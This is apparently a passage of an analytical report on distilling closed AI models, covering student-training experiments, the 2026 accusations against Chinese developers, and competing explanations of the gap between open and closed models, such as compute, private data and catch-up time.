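The "answers" in this experiment include some working. For a problem about parallel vectors, GPT-5.4 mini's answer sets up the equations and solves them. Training on final answers alone is much less effective. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after training on traces, and 6.1% after training on final answers. On the harder MATH test, the scores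 were 44.2% and 10.4%. A student that learns to write only the result has no room to work it out, so the low scores probably understate what a closed model's ordinary answers can teach.

Hiding a closed model's reasoning traces only partly limits distillation. Zhang and colleagues found that students generally learn more from a closed model's answers when reconstructed reasoning accompanies them, and *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the same. However, Zhang and colleagues' students learned about as well from R1's public traces, probably because R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally strong on these tests. Reconstructing a closed teacher's reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if that teacher is clearly better than the open ones.

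*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) makes one such comparison, though only in programming. Wang trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 examples. One copy learned from the reasoning and answers of Claude Fable 5, and the other from those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms, according to Wang, allow such training. On two sets of short Python problems, the copy trained on Claude's output scored 64.6% and 52.4%, and the copy trained on Qwen3.8-Max's output scored 47.0% and 24.6%.

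The difference is large, but each student was trained only once, and the scores fluctuated during training. Three-quarters of the way through, the student taught by Claude had dropped to 33.5% on the first set, 10 points below the other student. The prompts also came from recordings of Fable 5 at work, which may have favoured it as a teacher. Wang describes the reasoning as Fable 5's own, but Anthropic doesn't return the original text, so some or all of it may have been summaries.

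### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, American companies accused several Chinese developers of training on closed models' outputs at scale. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters (*OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, The News).

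Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

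The US government also accused six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It also reports that Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation. After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who described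 distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too.

Most of this reply is about whether distillation is wrong, and none of it describes what the companies did. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, which are based on account records and information from industry partners. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

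Even if every figure is right, the copying may have had little to do with mathematics and science. Anthropic lists programming and tool use as the main targets of MiniMax and Moonshot AI. It lists reasoning across many kinds of tasks only for DeepSeek, to which it attributes by far the least copying of the three.

### How much copying narrows the gap

Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It counts exchanges but doesn't compare models trained with and without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the September disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

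Lambert tried to judge the effect from the number of tokens collected. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, MiniMax and Moonshot AI together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion. He considers this enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but volume alone doesn't show that. At the same length, they contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's own students learned to reason from 4.3 billion. This comparison favors Anthropic's side, however, because those students had full reasoning traces.

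Lambert doubts that copying is "a crucial factor" for a different reason. He argues that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, where generating the model's own attempts is most of the cost and another model's text can't replace them. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says distillation is used mainly at the start of post-training, to give a model its first reasoning habits. It helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as the research-level physics of the CritPt benchmark, where American companies are far ahead.

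He adds two observations that weaken the case further. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, as OpenThoughts found when models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs beat those trained on R1's. Claude Fable 5 also probably came out too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, yet both were among the summer's best open models.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees with Lambert and points out that DeepSeek trained one precursor of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without example traces. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, and so has firsthand knowledge of the practice but some reason to play down its importance. The argument also fits large models better than small ones, because DeepSeek's small models did much better with distillation than with reinforcement learning alone.

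Anson Ho gives distillation more weight in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). He tentatively concludes that for companies with a tenth of the frontier's computing power, distillation narrows the gap by "several times" but doesn't close it. For example, if distillation made a company's computing power three times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

Ho's evidence comes from three places:

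- DeepSeek's students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on MATH.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its recipe included distillation along with much else, so Ho treats the saving as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

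Ho calls this evidence patchy, and none of it comes from a company copying a rival's closed model. OpenAI has complete access to its own models, and DeepSeek trained its student models on R1's full traces. (Ho says in a footnote that the students learned from R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek used ordinary fine-tuning on text.) A company that sees only answers or summaries should gain less, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it could gain much less.

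Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the gap as widening and narrowing in cycles. A closed developer finds a new method and moves ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They write that nothing stays secret forever, "especially when you factor in distillation", but they don't separate distillation's contribution from that of published research or independent work.

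Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly, for example by training the same large open model twice, with and without text from closed models, and comparing the scores. A company that has done this has little reason to publish it. The closest thing to a natural experiment is ByteDance. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro still led one list of scores on Humanity's Last Exam in March 2026, ahead of every open model on it. If the report is right, a Chinese developer can get close to the frontier without distilling rivals' models, at least if it is as large as ByteDance.

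Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to closed models would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt smaller, independent developers like Moonshot AI most. This is an analyst's forecast and has not yet been tested.

### Computing power

The difference in computing power is the best documented of the possible causes. Ho reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined. OpenAI spent even more.

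Data centres show a similar difference. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or 21 times Horinger's capacity. This compares one site with a whole company, and Chinese developers also use other sites and rent cloud capacity, so the true ratio between developers is smaller.

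Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 NVIDIA will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers. It also projects that NVIDIA's chips will deliver 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte of this memory. Together, these figures imply that Huawei's chips would provide about 1% as much total computing power as NVIDIA's.

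These are estimates of computing power. The claim that it causes the gap in test scores is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a developer with less computing power can run fewer experiments, train only smaller models and make fewer attempts per problem in reinforcement learning. Ho also argues that the gaps in computing power and ability have both stayed roughly constant, as one would expect if the first caused the second. But that pattern is weak evidence of causation.

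DeepSeek's R1 shows how loosely training compute and test scores can be related. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. Yet R1 matched o1-preview on several tests little more than four months after o1-preview's release.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, is an open model from a company with frontier-level computing power, data and methods, and it nearly matched GPT-5 on mathematics contests. Releasing a model's parameters evidently doesn't make it weaker. The gap between open and closed models comes largely from which companies choose to release their models, since most of the companies behind the best open models have had fewer resources. But gpt-oss-120b doesn't show which of OpenAI's advantages mattered, because it had all of them.

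### Private data and training tasks

American developers pay for training data that isn't publicly available. Beren says data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by hiring experts in mathematics, science, medicine and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. In his view, Chinese companies distil from Western models instead of from humans, as Western companies do, because it is much cheaper and almost as good.

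This could matter most on tests like Humanity's Last Exam, where a model needs specialist knowledge. A trace written by a chemist can contain a fact or technique that no existing model would supply. Reinforcement learning also needs suitable tasks with reliable checks. Lambert thinks that finding good prompts, especially ones that come with such tasks, is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set today.

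The evidence here is much thinner than for computing power. The payments show that closed developers value this data, but no one outside these companies can tell how many points it adds to a score. The advantage may also not last, since Beren and Interconnected both expect that China could build a similar industry if its developers needed one, although Beren does not know whether one already exists.

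### The time it takes to copy a method

Some of the lag would exist even if open and closed developers had equal resources, because a developer can't copy a method before it knows the method works. Ho cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months from limited public information. The team's version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies had reasoning models within months.

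If a developer takes two months to work out a new method and three to train a model with it, it will finish five months behind. That is close to the average lag of four months that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, but several other combinations of causes would give the same total, so the match doesn't show that copying time is the explanation. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so developers evidently have a lot left to find out even when they know that a method works.

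Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. On their set of tests, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model. In the next era, when developers competed mainly over agents that program and use tools, open models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. The team concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era, but there have been only three eras, and 6 months is well over half of 8.5.

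Closed developers can lengthen the wait by delaying the release of their models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Lambert, writing for Interconnects in early 2026, expected companies to offer their best models to outside developers later than before, partly to prevent distillation. That would delay everyone who learns from those models' outputs, including developers who follow the terms and only study what a new model can do.

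Passing a method on from a large open model to small ones takes much less time. DeepSeek released its six students together with R1.
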